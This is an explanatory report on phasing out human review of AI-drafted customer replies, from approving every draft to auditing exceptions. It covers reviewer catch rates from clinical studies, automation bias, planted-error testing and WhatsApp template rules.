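# Withdrawing human review from AI-written customer messages in stages: from approving every draft to auditing exceptions

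## What does it mean to withdraw human review in stages?

Many companies now use a large language model, a program that generates text, to write their replies to customers. They commonly begin with full review, in which a member of staff reads every draft before it is sent and approves, edits or rejects it. Withdrawing that review in stages means letting some kinds of message go out unread, then more kinds as evidence accumulates that the drafts are good enough. By the end, staff mostly read messages that customers have already received.

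The main reason to withdraw review is the time it takes to read every draft. Suppose a company sends 10,000 replies a day, 300 of them about refunds, and a reviewer needs one minute per draft. Reviewing every reply takes about 167 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the refund replies takes five hours. Customers also get answers sooner when drafts don't wait for review.

Managers are under pressure to make that saving. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025, and 91% said executives were pushing them to adopt AI. In an April release, Gartner (2026) reported that only 31% of service leaders had made or planned AI-driven layoffs through early 2027, while 85% were widening the duties of their human staff.

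The saving must be weighed against errors, liability and lost trust. Material errors matter most here, meaning those that could mislead or harm the customer or bind the company, unlike a clumsy phrase. Software also repeats its mistakes. Carter (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, an explainer for the trade publication CX Today, observes that one employee's mistake calls for coaching, while a system that makes the same mistake 10,000 times in a month creates a problem for the board. At the invented company, an outdated refund deadline in the help pages could reach 300 customers a day until somebody noticed.

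Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made service easier, and 87% said it was essential that they could still reach a person. In a separate survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The Better Business Bureau, which collects consumer complaints in North America, found negative sentiment in over 90% of nearly 20,000 business reviews that mentioned AI, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). People with a grievance are more likely to write a review, so that figure is weak evidence of how often AI replies go wrong. Being able to reach a person is also different from having a person review the draft, and customers can't see whether that review happens.

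### The path of one reply

Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, includes a worked example of how a program drafts one reply. A customer tries to add a colleague to a shared workspace and gets the message "seat limit reached". The program finds three similar support tickets and two help-centre articles, then looks up the customer's account, where all ten seats are in use. After these searches, the language model drafts a reply explaining that the plan is full and that the customer can either deactivate a former member or buy more seats. The whole run takes 3.1 seconds, and the drafting step costs about a cent.

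A draft is only as accurate as the facts the program retrieved. In the same example, drafts keep describing an old export dialog because the index of help articles is out of date. The model is working normally, and the drafts read as smoothly as correct ones.

Automatic checks can run before a message is sent. A few lines of code can confirm that every help article linked in the draft exists, and other checks can determine whether the program should answer at all. Microsoft's Case Management Agent for customer service hands a case to an employee, without drafting anything, if it cannot determine a supported language. If it cannot identify what the customer wants, it writes a clarifying question. The program sends this question directly to the customer in the fully autonomous setting, while an employee reviews and sends it in the semi-autonomous setting. A customer who still needs help after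 an automatic answer is transferred to an employee, which is called escalation.

A reviewer can hold back a draft before it is sent, an employee can watch the conversation and step in, or an auditor can read messages after they go out. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, Tarralle, who leads AI solutions at the software vendor Zingtree, distinguishes two ways to step in during a conversation. In a takeover, the employee takes over the conversation. In an assist, the employee tells the AI system what to answer and lets it continue, which takes less of the employee's time. Tarralle counts live watching as oversight only if the observer can pause the system, take over or reverse an action.

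A reviewer who spots a wrong refund amount before the message is sent spares that customer the error. An auditor who spots it afterwards can send the customer a correction and have the cause repaired, but this mostly benefits later customers. Langfuse's example runs two automatic checks on every sent reply, one for other people's personal data and one for unauthorised promises of refunds or discounts. Both use an LLM judge, a language model that grades messages written by an AI system. The checks flag replies so that staff can follow up quickly, but they don't block them.

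The company also loses information when it stops reviewing. Under full review, each edit shows where a draft fell short, and the company gets this measurement from work it already pays for. Once replies go out directly, nobody edits them, so Langfuse falls back on indirect signs, such as a customer asking for a human or rephrasing the same question. Those signs can reveal an unhelpful answer, but they are much less reliable for detecting a wrong answer that satisfies the customer, such as confirmation of a refund the customer isn't owed.

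### Four stages

The usual progression has four stages, which differ in who reads which message and when.

| Stage | What people read before sending | What goes out without prior review | What people read after sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every draft | Nothing | Spot checks, if any |
| Templates | The standard wording, once, when they approve it; every draft that departs from it | Messages built from approved wording | Complaints and, in careful firms, a sample |
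| Confidence threshold | Drafts that score at or below the threshold | Drafts that score above it | Complaints and, in careful firms, a sample |
| Audit | Few drafts or none | Most messages | A sample, plus exceptions |

A template is wording that people have approved in advance, with slots for details such as a name, a date or an amount. The reviewer judges the wording without knowing which customer will receive it or what will fill the slots. At the threshold stage, software scores each draft on how likely it is meant to be right, and people choose the cut-off that determines how each draft is handled. At the audit stage, people read a sample of messages and use it to draw conclusions about the ones they have not read. They also review exceptions, which are messages that a rule, a score or a complaint has flagged.

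Coverage is the share of messages sent without prior review. It is zero under full review. With templates, it depends on how many messages fit the approved wording. With a threshold, it depends on the cut-off, so a company can raise coverage just by changing that number. If the invented company kept only refund replies under full review and sent everything else without review, its coverage would be 97%.

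Scales of this kind are older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and their scale became the standard reference. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to object, at level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to anyone. Full review corresponds to level 5. Audit falls somewhere between 7 and 9, because people learn of some messages and never of others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For customer messages, software retrieves and interprets the facts from the first day, and the stages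 change only how much say a person keeps over choosing and sending the reply. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which fits an employee who used to write replies and now approves or samples them.

### Message classes

A company can move each message class between stages separately. A message class is a group of messages of one kind, such as delivery dates or refund replies. Promotion moves a class to a stage with less human review, and demotion moves it back to one with more. At any one time, the invented company could have password resets at the audit stage, delivery dates at the confidence-threshold stage, order confirmations at the template stage and refunds under full review.

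Microsoft's product already has a separate setting for each line of business: full automation, mandatory review by an employee, shadow mode, or disabled. In shadow mode, the program records what it would have answered on live cases but sends no email. Tarralle, an adviser, reports that most organisations run several degrees of oversight at once, depending on the kind of request, but this is his impression and he gives no count.

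Classes matter because an average over all messages can hide a class with a high error rate. Suppose one refund reply in ten at the invented company contains a material error and all other messages are correct. That makes 30 bad replies a day, or 0.3% of all messages. A manager who looked only at the overall accuracy of 99.7% might well promote every class.

The boundary of a class can be hard to draw. *How To Scale B2B Customer Support With AI* (Das, 2026), a guide from the software vendor ClearFeed, gives the example of a customer who asks how to set up single sign-on. The request may call for documented instructions, help with failed logins or a change to administrator access, and these carry quite different risks. Refund replies also vary, since some explain the policy and others tell a customer that money is coming. Carter would sort the work by what the AI system does: sampled checks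 where it drafts language, thresholds and spot checks where it recommends a decision, and mandatory approval where it changes money, identity or access. A promise of a refund fits this scheme badly because it is only language but may still bind the company.

### Where the order comes from

The order of the four stages is a convention. No statistical or legal principle requires templates to come before thresholds, and some firms skip stages or combine them, for instance by scoring drafts and restricting them to approved wording. The published plans have little in common except that people check drafts, or the software starts with easy questions, before it answers widely on its own.

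*How to implement AI in customer support*, Indriawan's guide for the vendor eesel, goes directly from drafts that a human sends to automation by confidence score, with no template stage. Langfuse's guide uses no score and has three phases, which are offline testing, drafts that staff edit and send, and direct answers. It suggests that a cautious company could first automate only the categories in which staff had made few changes to the drafts. *Phased Deployment*, from Fin, which sells an AI service agent, stages the rollout by type of question, starting with topics such as order status and password resets. Microsoft treats email templates as an optional drafting aid that works at either level of automation.

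Das disagrees with the convention on substance. His plan has five stages: offline tests, shadow mode, private drafts, public answers and, finally, actions in other systems. He advises against using model confidence as a safety control, and would first apply fixed rules to known dangers such as security issues, legal threats and payment disputes. On that view, the threshold stage uses the wrong criterion, whatever number the company picks.

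Most of these plans come from vendors, who have a commercial interest in plans that end in automation. The company in Langfuse's example is fictional, and Das reports no results from a live rollout, so their plans are best read as advice based on experience. Accounts from other sources are scarcer. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged deployment at the Russian firm T-Tech. In medicine, the US state of Utah set three phases of review for AI prescription renewals.

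Many automated systems may never have had full human review to withdraw. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public designs on n8n, a platform for building automated workflows from ready-made blocks. They detected a human approval step before an external action, such as sending an email, in 2.78% of the designs. In 26.52% the model's output could reach such an action directly, and in 41.80% it first passed through automatic checks or branching. These are shared designs, many of them probably tutorials or demonstrations, and they cover far more than customer service. The count can also miss human review that happens outside the workflow. For example, one design saves each reply as a Gmail draft that someone must still send, so it doesn't need a separate approval step.

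## How well does full human review catch bad drafts?

An approval step protects a customer only if the reviewer notices the draft's errors. The catch rate is the share of material errors that reviewers notice and correct. A company that gives up full review loses only the corrections its reviewers would have made, so it needs to know the catch rate before it can judge any later stage. The closest measurements come from medicine, where some hospitals have used software since 2023 to draft doctors' replies to written questions that patients send through an online portal.

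### A test with known errors

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit before sending them to fictitious patients, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained. Physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

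Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Five physicians noticed that error. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in place. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

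The one-third figure is rough. Twenty physicians each reviewing four errors had 80 chances to catch one, and even if all 80 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 45%. Four errors also can't represent every kind of mistake. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty, so they saw errors far more often than a reviewer of mostly good drafts would.

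Other studies report higher rates for easier tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well clinicians spot missing information. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that could be inferred from the rest of the report. They caught 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. Rates can vary this much on the same task, so a team's average can be a poor estimate of any one member's rate.

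### How many bad messages still go out

The number of bad messages a company sends is the number of drafts, times the share with a material error, times the share of those that reviewers miss. If 2% of the invented company's 10,000 daily drafts contain a material error, 200 drafts are bad each day. Reviewers who catch a third of them stop about 67, and about 133 still go out. The table repeats this calculation for other values.

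| Drafts with a material error | Bad messages sent per day if reviewers catch a third | If they catch half | If they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (200 drafts) | 133 | 100 | 20 |
| 1% (100 drafts) | 67 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5% (50 drafts) | 33 | 25 | 5 |

At a catch rate of one third, full review lowers the error rate of sent messages from 2% to 1.33%. This takes 167 hours of reading a day, or about two and a half hours for each error caught. Review is much more efficient for refund replies. At the error rate of one in ten assumed earlier, five hours of reading stops ten bad replies, or one every half hour.

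A low catch rate also makes the company underestimate its error rate. Reviewers correct 67 drafts in 10,000, so the recorded error rate is 0.67% when the true rate is 2%. For refunds, it is 3.3% instead of 10%. The true rate is the recorded rate divided by the catch rate, but the company can't work out the catch rate from the record alone. Langfuse's advice to automate first where staff make few changes therefore carries a risk, because staff may make few changes either when the drafts are good or when nobody reads them closely. At T-Tech, too, employees' decisions to accept or reject drafts were a noisy signal of quality.

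### Drafts in daily hospital use

In studies of hospitals that use such drafts on real messages, most clinicians ignored most drafts, which seems at first to contradict Biro and colleagues. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals in a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its instructions to the model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists other live trials with similar rates of use, from 12% to 20%. In one of these trials, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

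The drafts saved little time. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, followed 122 physicians in San Diego, 52 of whom had volunteered to receive drafts. They randomly assigned the volunteers to start immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with the 70 physicians who received no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, drafts were associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies, but no significant change in writing time. This was an early system, but Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, also found added reading time and little overall saving in a Dutch hospital in 2024. Clinicians who made real use of a draft took a median of 53 seconds before they began to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who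 started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, so total times were almost equal, at 153 and 157 seconds.

New York did somewhat better, with turnaround 6.76% faster. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the gain at about 20 seconds per message but cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it. The software wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

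A clinician who starts from a blank page discards any errors in the draft, so hospitals may have stopped more than a third of bad drafts simply by not using them. But clinicians also reject drafts for being too long or too sweet in tone, and these studies measured use, time and wording, not the errors that remained in the drafts people kept. The software also matters. In San Diego, each physician had to choose between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply", and the Dutch system did not let anyone send a draft straight away. At a support desk where one click approves the draft, accepting it is easiest.

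*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, has the largest collection of messages, with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians. The researchers used 144,000 of them to train models and tested drafts on about 700 cases. Clinicians didn't edit these drafts in live work, so a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete. The best systems would have cut that editing by 25% to 26%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, editing would have fallen by just 24%. Much of what people change in a draft therefore reflects their own habits and judgement, and it would be a mistake to count every edit as an error caught.

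Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%, a difference that bears on errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that her diet might need adjusting. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Even if every sentence in the draft were true, it would still be a bad reply, and a reviewer who checks only the sentences on the screen would pass it. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) points out that the published results don't measure clinicians' time or harm to patients.

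### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how well 27 radiologists caught wrong suggestions. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46%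 for very experienced readers. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a pilot in which a support team sees a run of good drafts. Unlike in ordinary work, the system was simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases.

Other experiments differ on whether wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would be alone or merely fails to help them. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder result on questions where the model had low confidence. Assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the difference was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, but people who saw the model's output still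 adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Even this milder result is a problem for a company, because reviewers are there to catch wrong drafts.

Fluent writing makes errors harder for reviewers to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research which found that people take a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a text is accurate. But a fluent draft with citations can still give customers last year's refund deadline.

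### Why attention falls as drafts improve

The decline can be explained without assuming that reviewers are careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute adds less to that chance than the one before. A reviewer who weighs time against the damage from missed errors will stop when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time.

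Let q be the share of drafts with an error, c the minutes lost when an error gets out, and R the minutes it takes to repair one before sending. In Lijo's model, checking is worth the time only when q is above a break-even rate, q₀ = κ/(c − R). Above that rate, the best checking time per draft is κ × ln(q/q₀), and the reviewer catches a share 1 − q₀/q of the errors. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, values that suit a research brief better than a customer reply. These put q₀ at about 0.85%. When 10% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each draft and catches 92% of the errors. At 2%, the reviewer spends about four minutes and catches 58%, and at 1%, less than a minute and 15%. In all three cases, about 0.85% of drafts are sent with an error. Until the error rate falls below q₀, better drafts make review faster but don't make the sent messages more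 accurate.

The reviewer in this model knows the error rate and takes the customer's loss into account. Real reviewers may do neither. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are will let up to ten times as many through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When told the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test does not show whether people would react as sharply.

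Reviewers who are paid for correct results can have less reason to read carefully as drafts improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why reliable systems make human vigilance costly to sustain, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend their argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If 2% of drafts are faulty, careful reading changes the outcome for at most one draft in 50. At 0.2%, that falls to one in 500, and the reward for correct results must be about ten times as large to motivate the same care. Yin and colleagues prove that every payment scheme based only on the accuracy of finished work has this problem, although the required pay can grow more slowly under some schemes. Their proof assumes that reviewers respond only to money and effort. Many support agents also care about the customer, so the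 result describes a pressure on them and does not predict what each will do.

Evidence from people is thinner than the theory. Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts in their test had dulled the physicians' attention, but they did not vary the number of faulty drafts to test this. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) fit the models fairly well. Users said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, time was short or they had confidence in the AI. Some did so deliberately, while others noticed only later that they had been checking less. One of them recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led to more careful checking.

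### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by slipping drafts with known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. It needs to decide beforehand what counts as a material error, since even experts disagree about this. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only weakly on which automated error flags were justified.

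Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors either by altering good drafts, for instance by changing an amount, or by reusing past drafts in which somebody found a real mistake. Altered drafts are easy to produce in any number but may look artificial. Past mistakes are realistic but include only the kinds of error that somebody once noticed. Somebody must also confirm that each planted error is there. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Support drafts can have the same problem if, for example, the delivery date appears in both the greeting and the body.

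The software must stop any draft with a planted error from reaching the customer, whatever the reviewer decides, and supply a proper reply instead. A catch counts only if the reviewer corrects the planted error, since a physician could improve a draft's tone and still leave the wrong medicine in it. The company should also record how often reviewers change drafts that were already sound, because a reviewer who rewrites everything will have a high catch rate but save no time.

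The measured catch rate depends on the mix of errors in the test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' test caught a quarter to a third of each type, doing no worse on omissions than on factual errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The same doubt applies to any company's test and is a good reason to report the catch rate separately for each type of error.

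If reviewers catch 33 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 25% to 43%. If they catch 10 of 30, it runs from about 19% to 51%. The invented company could collect 100 results in two weeks by planting ten errors a day, which would add ten minutes of reading a day. That is enough to judge the team, but each of the 21 reviewers would see only about five errors, far too few to judge any one of them.

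### Remedies

Planted errors may also improve attention, if reviewers know that some drafts are tests. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted error that a reviewer corrects. The reward for careful reading then depends on how many errors the company plants and how much it pays, rather than on how often the AI is wrong. If natural errors at the invented company fell to 0.2% of drafts, planting errors in another 1% would mean that reviewers met an error in roughly one draft in 80 instead of one in 500. The guarantee that this works is mathematical and rests on the same assumptions about reviewers' motives as the problem it solves. It also fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted drafts. The interviewee who was "snapped" back to attention by a false citation offers some evidence that finding an error may help even without a bonus, but that is one person's memory.

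A minimum reading time, which keeps the approve button locked for some seconds, has only indirect support. In Lijo's search model, if one minute of reading catches a third of the errors, two minutes catch 56%, and catching 90% takes nearly six minutes. At that rate, 10,000 drafts a day would take about 950 hours, or 118 full shifts, so the company could review only a few classes this way, such as refunds. The model also assumes that the reviewer spends the whole time searching, which a locked button can't ensure. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes from its interviews that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight. Very short approval times are still worth recording, because two seconds is too short to check an account history.

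The closest experiment suggests that highlighting the claims to check may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people who verified the work of AI agents. With a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. That added confidence could mislead a company deciding how much review it needs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations of an AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

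Highlights also miss omissions, because they can mark only what is in the draft. A checklist of what the reply should contain can reveal what is missing. For a refund reply, it might include the amount, the deadline, the payment method and any condition the customer has to meet. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges detected omissions much better when they first listed the facts from the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, although even the best method found only 36.9% of the faulty notes. They did not test the checklist on people.

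Making each fact quicker to verify has the strongest support in theory. In Lijo's model, a shorter search time reduces missed errors and total cost, while a more accurate drafter mainly saves time. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which is consistent with this, but the result comes from a different task than the one-third figure and doesn't prove that the layout made the difference. At a support desk, the screen could show the order record and the current policy next to the sentence that relies on them.

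A second reader could help too. If two people each catch a third of the errors independently, together they catch 56%. The real gain would be smaller because colleagues tend to miss the same difficult errors. A second reader also doubles the total reading time.

### From clinicians to support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI suggestions in customer support, measured the gains at this stage. It analysed data from 5,172 support agents, whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant proposed replies during live chats, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality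 of their work fell slightly.

These gains are larger than any time savings in the hospital studies, likely because support questions repeat more often, so more suggestions can be used without editing. But the study doesn't report what share of bad drafts agents caught. It measured quality by outcomes such as issue resolution and customer satisfaction, and a wrong promise of a refund may score well on both. The small decline among the best agents could mean that they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written, though the averages can't establish this.

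Automation bias is not limited to doctors. Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than colleagues without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The catch rate of one third is harder to apply to support desks, which differ from clinics in ways that could raise or lower it.

Many errors in support messages are easier to spot than errors in a diagnosis. A reviewer can check a refund amount or delivery date against the company's records without any special judgement, so support staff may do better than the physicians on such facts. But physicians are highly trained and could have written the reply themselves, while a draft may seem better informed about the product than a new support agent is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior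 trainees agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Support agents may also see less at stake in a delivery query than a doctor sees in a possible blood clot, and they handle far more messages in a day.

The four errors in Biro and colleagues' test resemble errors that could occur at a support desk. The misspelled medicine is like a wrong product name, which a careful reader can spot in the draft. The outdated vaccination advice is like an old refund deadline, which a reviewer will catch only if somebody has told the team about the change. The two missed emergencies are like a draft that answers a complaint about a late parcel correctly and politely but overlooks the customer's mention of a payment they don't recognise, which could be fraud. The reviewer has to check the customer's message to see the omission. Until the invented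 company has tested its own staff, it can reasonably plan on reviewers catching one third of errors involving outdated information or overlooked problems. Reviewers probably catch a larger share of wrong amounts and dates when they can compare them with a record on the same screen.

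## What do pre-approved templates make safe, and what do they leave open?

At the template stage, people read the wording once, before any customer receives it. When a request comes in, software classifies it, picks the matching template, fills the slots from the customer's records and sends the message without anyone reviewing it. If no template fits, the software drafts a reply and a reviewer reads it.

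Reviewers can read templates much more carefully than they could read individual drafts. Suppose the invented company writes 20 templates for refund replies and two people each spend half an hour on every one. That takes 20 hours, about as long as four days of reading refund drafts one by one. The extra time per template should raise the catch rate, as Lijo's search model predicts. Care also matters more because a mistake in a template, such as an outdated deadline, reaches everyone who receives it, whereas individual drafts may go wrong one time in ten or one in fifty.

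Approval settles the tone, the promises and the conditions in the text, but not whether a particular customer should receive it.

### How much of the message people have approved

With fixed text, such as instructions for resetting a password, the approvers see exactly what the customer will see. The only errors the software can make are choosing the wrong text or sending it to the wrong person.

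Slots add another source of error. An example in Meta's *Template fundamentals*, a guide for businesses that write to customers on WhatsApp, reads "Thank you, *first name*! Your order number is *order number*." The business submits it for approval with a sample name, Pablo, and later sends it to Jessica. The risk depends on what a slot can hold. An order number has a known format and can be checked against a record. But if a language model writes a sentence into a "reason for refusal" slot, nobody has approved the most sensitive part of the message. Meta's *Template review* lists too many slots for the length of the message as a common reason for rejection, and a template may not begin or end with a slot.

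The loosest design lets the model reword the template. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes response texts at the Brazilian bank Nubank that the AI agent "adapts and condenses". The reply can then fit the conversation better, but the model regains some of the freedom that approval removed. It might shorten "within five working days after we have inspected the item" to "within five working days", which drops the condition and changes the promise. A company can limit this risk by letting the model write the greeting and linking sentences while code checks that the sentences with promises or conditions appear word for word. Without that check, the message is in effect a new draft, and the template's approval gives little assurance about it.

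### Approved replies before large language models

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a feature of Google's email app Inbox that offered three short replies to an incoming message, any of which the user could send with one tap. A neural network trained on real emails estimated how likely each reply was. Because real emails also contain replies such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", the engineers let the program suggest only sentences from a vetted set. To build the set, they collected the most frequent anonymised sentences and grouped them by meaning, for instance as thanks or apologies. Human raters then checked whether the leading sentences in each group belonged there.

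The raters judged each sentence without an email to answer, so they could not tell whether "Sure, I'll be there" was the right reply to a particular invitation. The user decided that. A separate filter first checked whether a message suited a short reply, and let through about 11%. Of the suggestions that people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. If the program had sent its top suggestion automatically, it would have differed from the user's choice in more than half of these cases. The difference would often have mattered, because the program avoided showing two replies with the same meaning. An email often doesn't contain the information needed to choose between replies, such as whether the user can attend a meeting. Similarly, a customer's complaint about a refund doesn't establish whether the company owes one.

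Customer support adopted similar tools. Staff at Uber had to sort each request into one of thousands of types, then search a large bank of templates for a suitable reply. For *COTA* (2018), Molino, Zheng and Wang built software that suggested three types and three templates based on the request and trip details. In a live comparison, it cut the time to resolve an issue by 10% without lowering customer satisfaction. Microsoft later suggested replies from a set of 200 templates for 22 products. According to *Explicit and Implicit Semantic Ranking Framework* (2023), support staff composed replies 38.7% faster with these suggestions.

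A person still chose the reply in all three systems, so these results don't show how often the software would have misled customers on its own. None of the tests compared sending templates unread with reviewing every message, and there is almost no controlled evidence on this stage. The nearest figure comes from T-Tech, where experts found errors in 25.9% of a scripted bot's interactions, mostly actions unrelated to the customer's need (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*).

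### WhatsApp's approval rules and sending limits

Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, updated in September 2026, lets a company start a conversation only with an approved template and use each template only for its designated purpose. Each message from the customer opens or restarts a 24-hour window in which the company can reply in free-form text. According to Meta's *Service messages*, these replies need no prior approval. The company may also automate them if customers have a prompt and clear route to further help, such as a human agent, a phone number or a support form.

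An AI system that answers a refund question within the day therefore doesn't need Meta to approve its wording. If the customer hasn't written again and the company wants to tell them three days later that the refund has gone through, it needs an approved template.

Meta uses automated systems and human reviewers to check each new or edited template, which can take up to 24 hours. The published grounds for rejection include formatting faults, duplicate wording, threats, and requests for sensitive data such as full card numbers. They do not include a wrong return period or refund deadline, so the company sending the messages still has to check its own facts before it submits the template. Meta also uses machine learning to screen the values in the slots to protect the platform's security, but this does not check an amount against the sender's order records.

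After approval, Meta judges templates by how recipients react. It rates them green, yellow or red, and Meta's *Template quality rating* lists negative feedback and low reading rates as reasons for a poor rating. According to Meta's *Template pausing*, Meta pauses a template for three hours the first time it falls to the lowest rating, pauses it for six hours the second time, and disables it the third time.

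Meta also releases some templates gradually, sending messages up to an undisclosed number and holding the rest while it waits for feedback. It sends the held messages if the feedback is good or too little arrives in time, and drops them if the feedback is bad. According to Meta's *Template pacing*, Meta does this for utility templates, such as order confirmations, only in the seven days after it has paused another of the company's utility templates. A company with no recent pause could therefore send a new refund notice with a wrong deadline to every recipient without such a hold.

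Meta also limits how many different people a company can write to outside the window in any 24 hours. Meta's *Messaging Limits* lists the steps as 250, 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and no limit. A company can qualify for the second step by verifying its business, or by delivering 2,000 messages to different people within 30 days from highly rated templates. Meta then analyses the quality of the company's messages before deciding. After that, Meta raises the limit automatically, within six hours, if the company's messages rate well and it has used at least half its limit in the past week. Before October 2025, a phone number that kept a bad rating for seven days dropped back one step. Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* confirms that a falling rating no longer lowers the limit, although Meta can still pause a company's templates or restrict its account.

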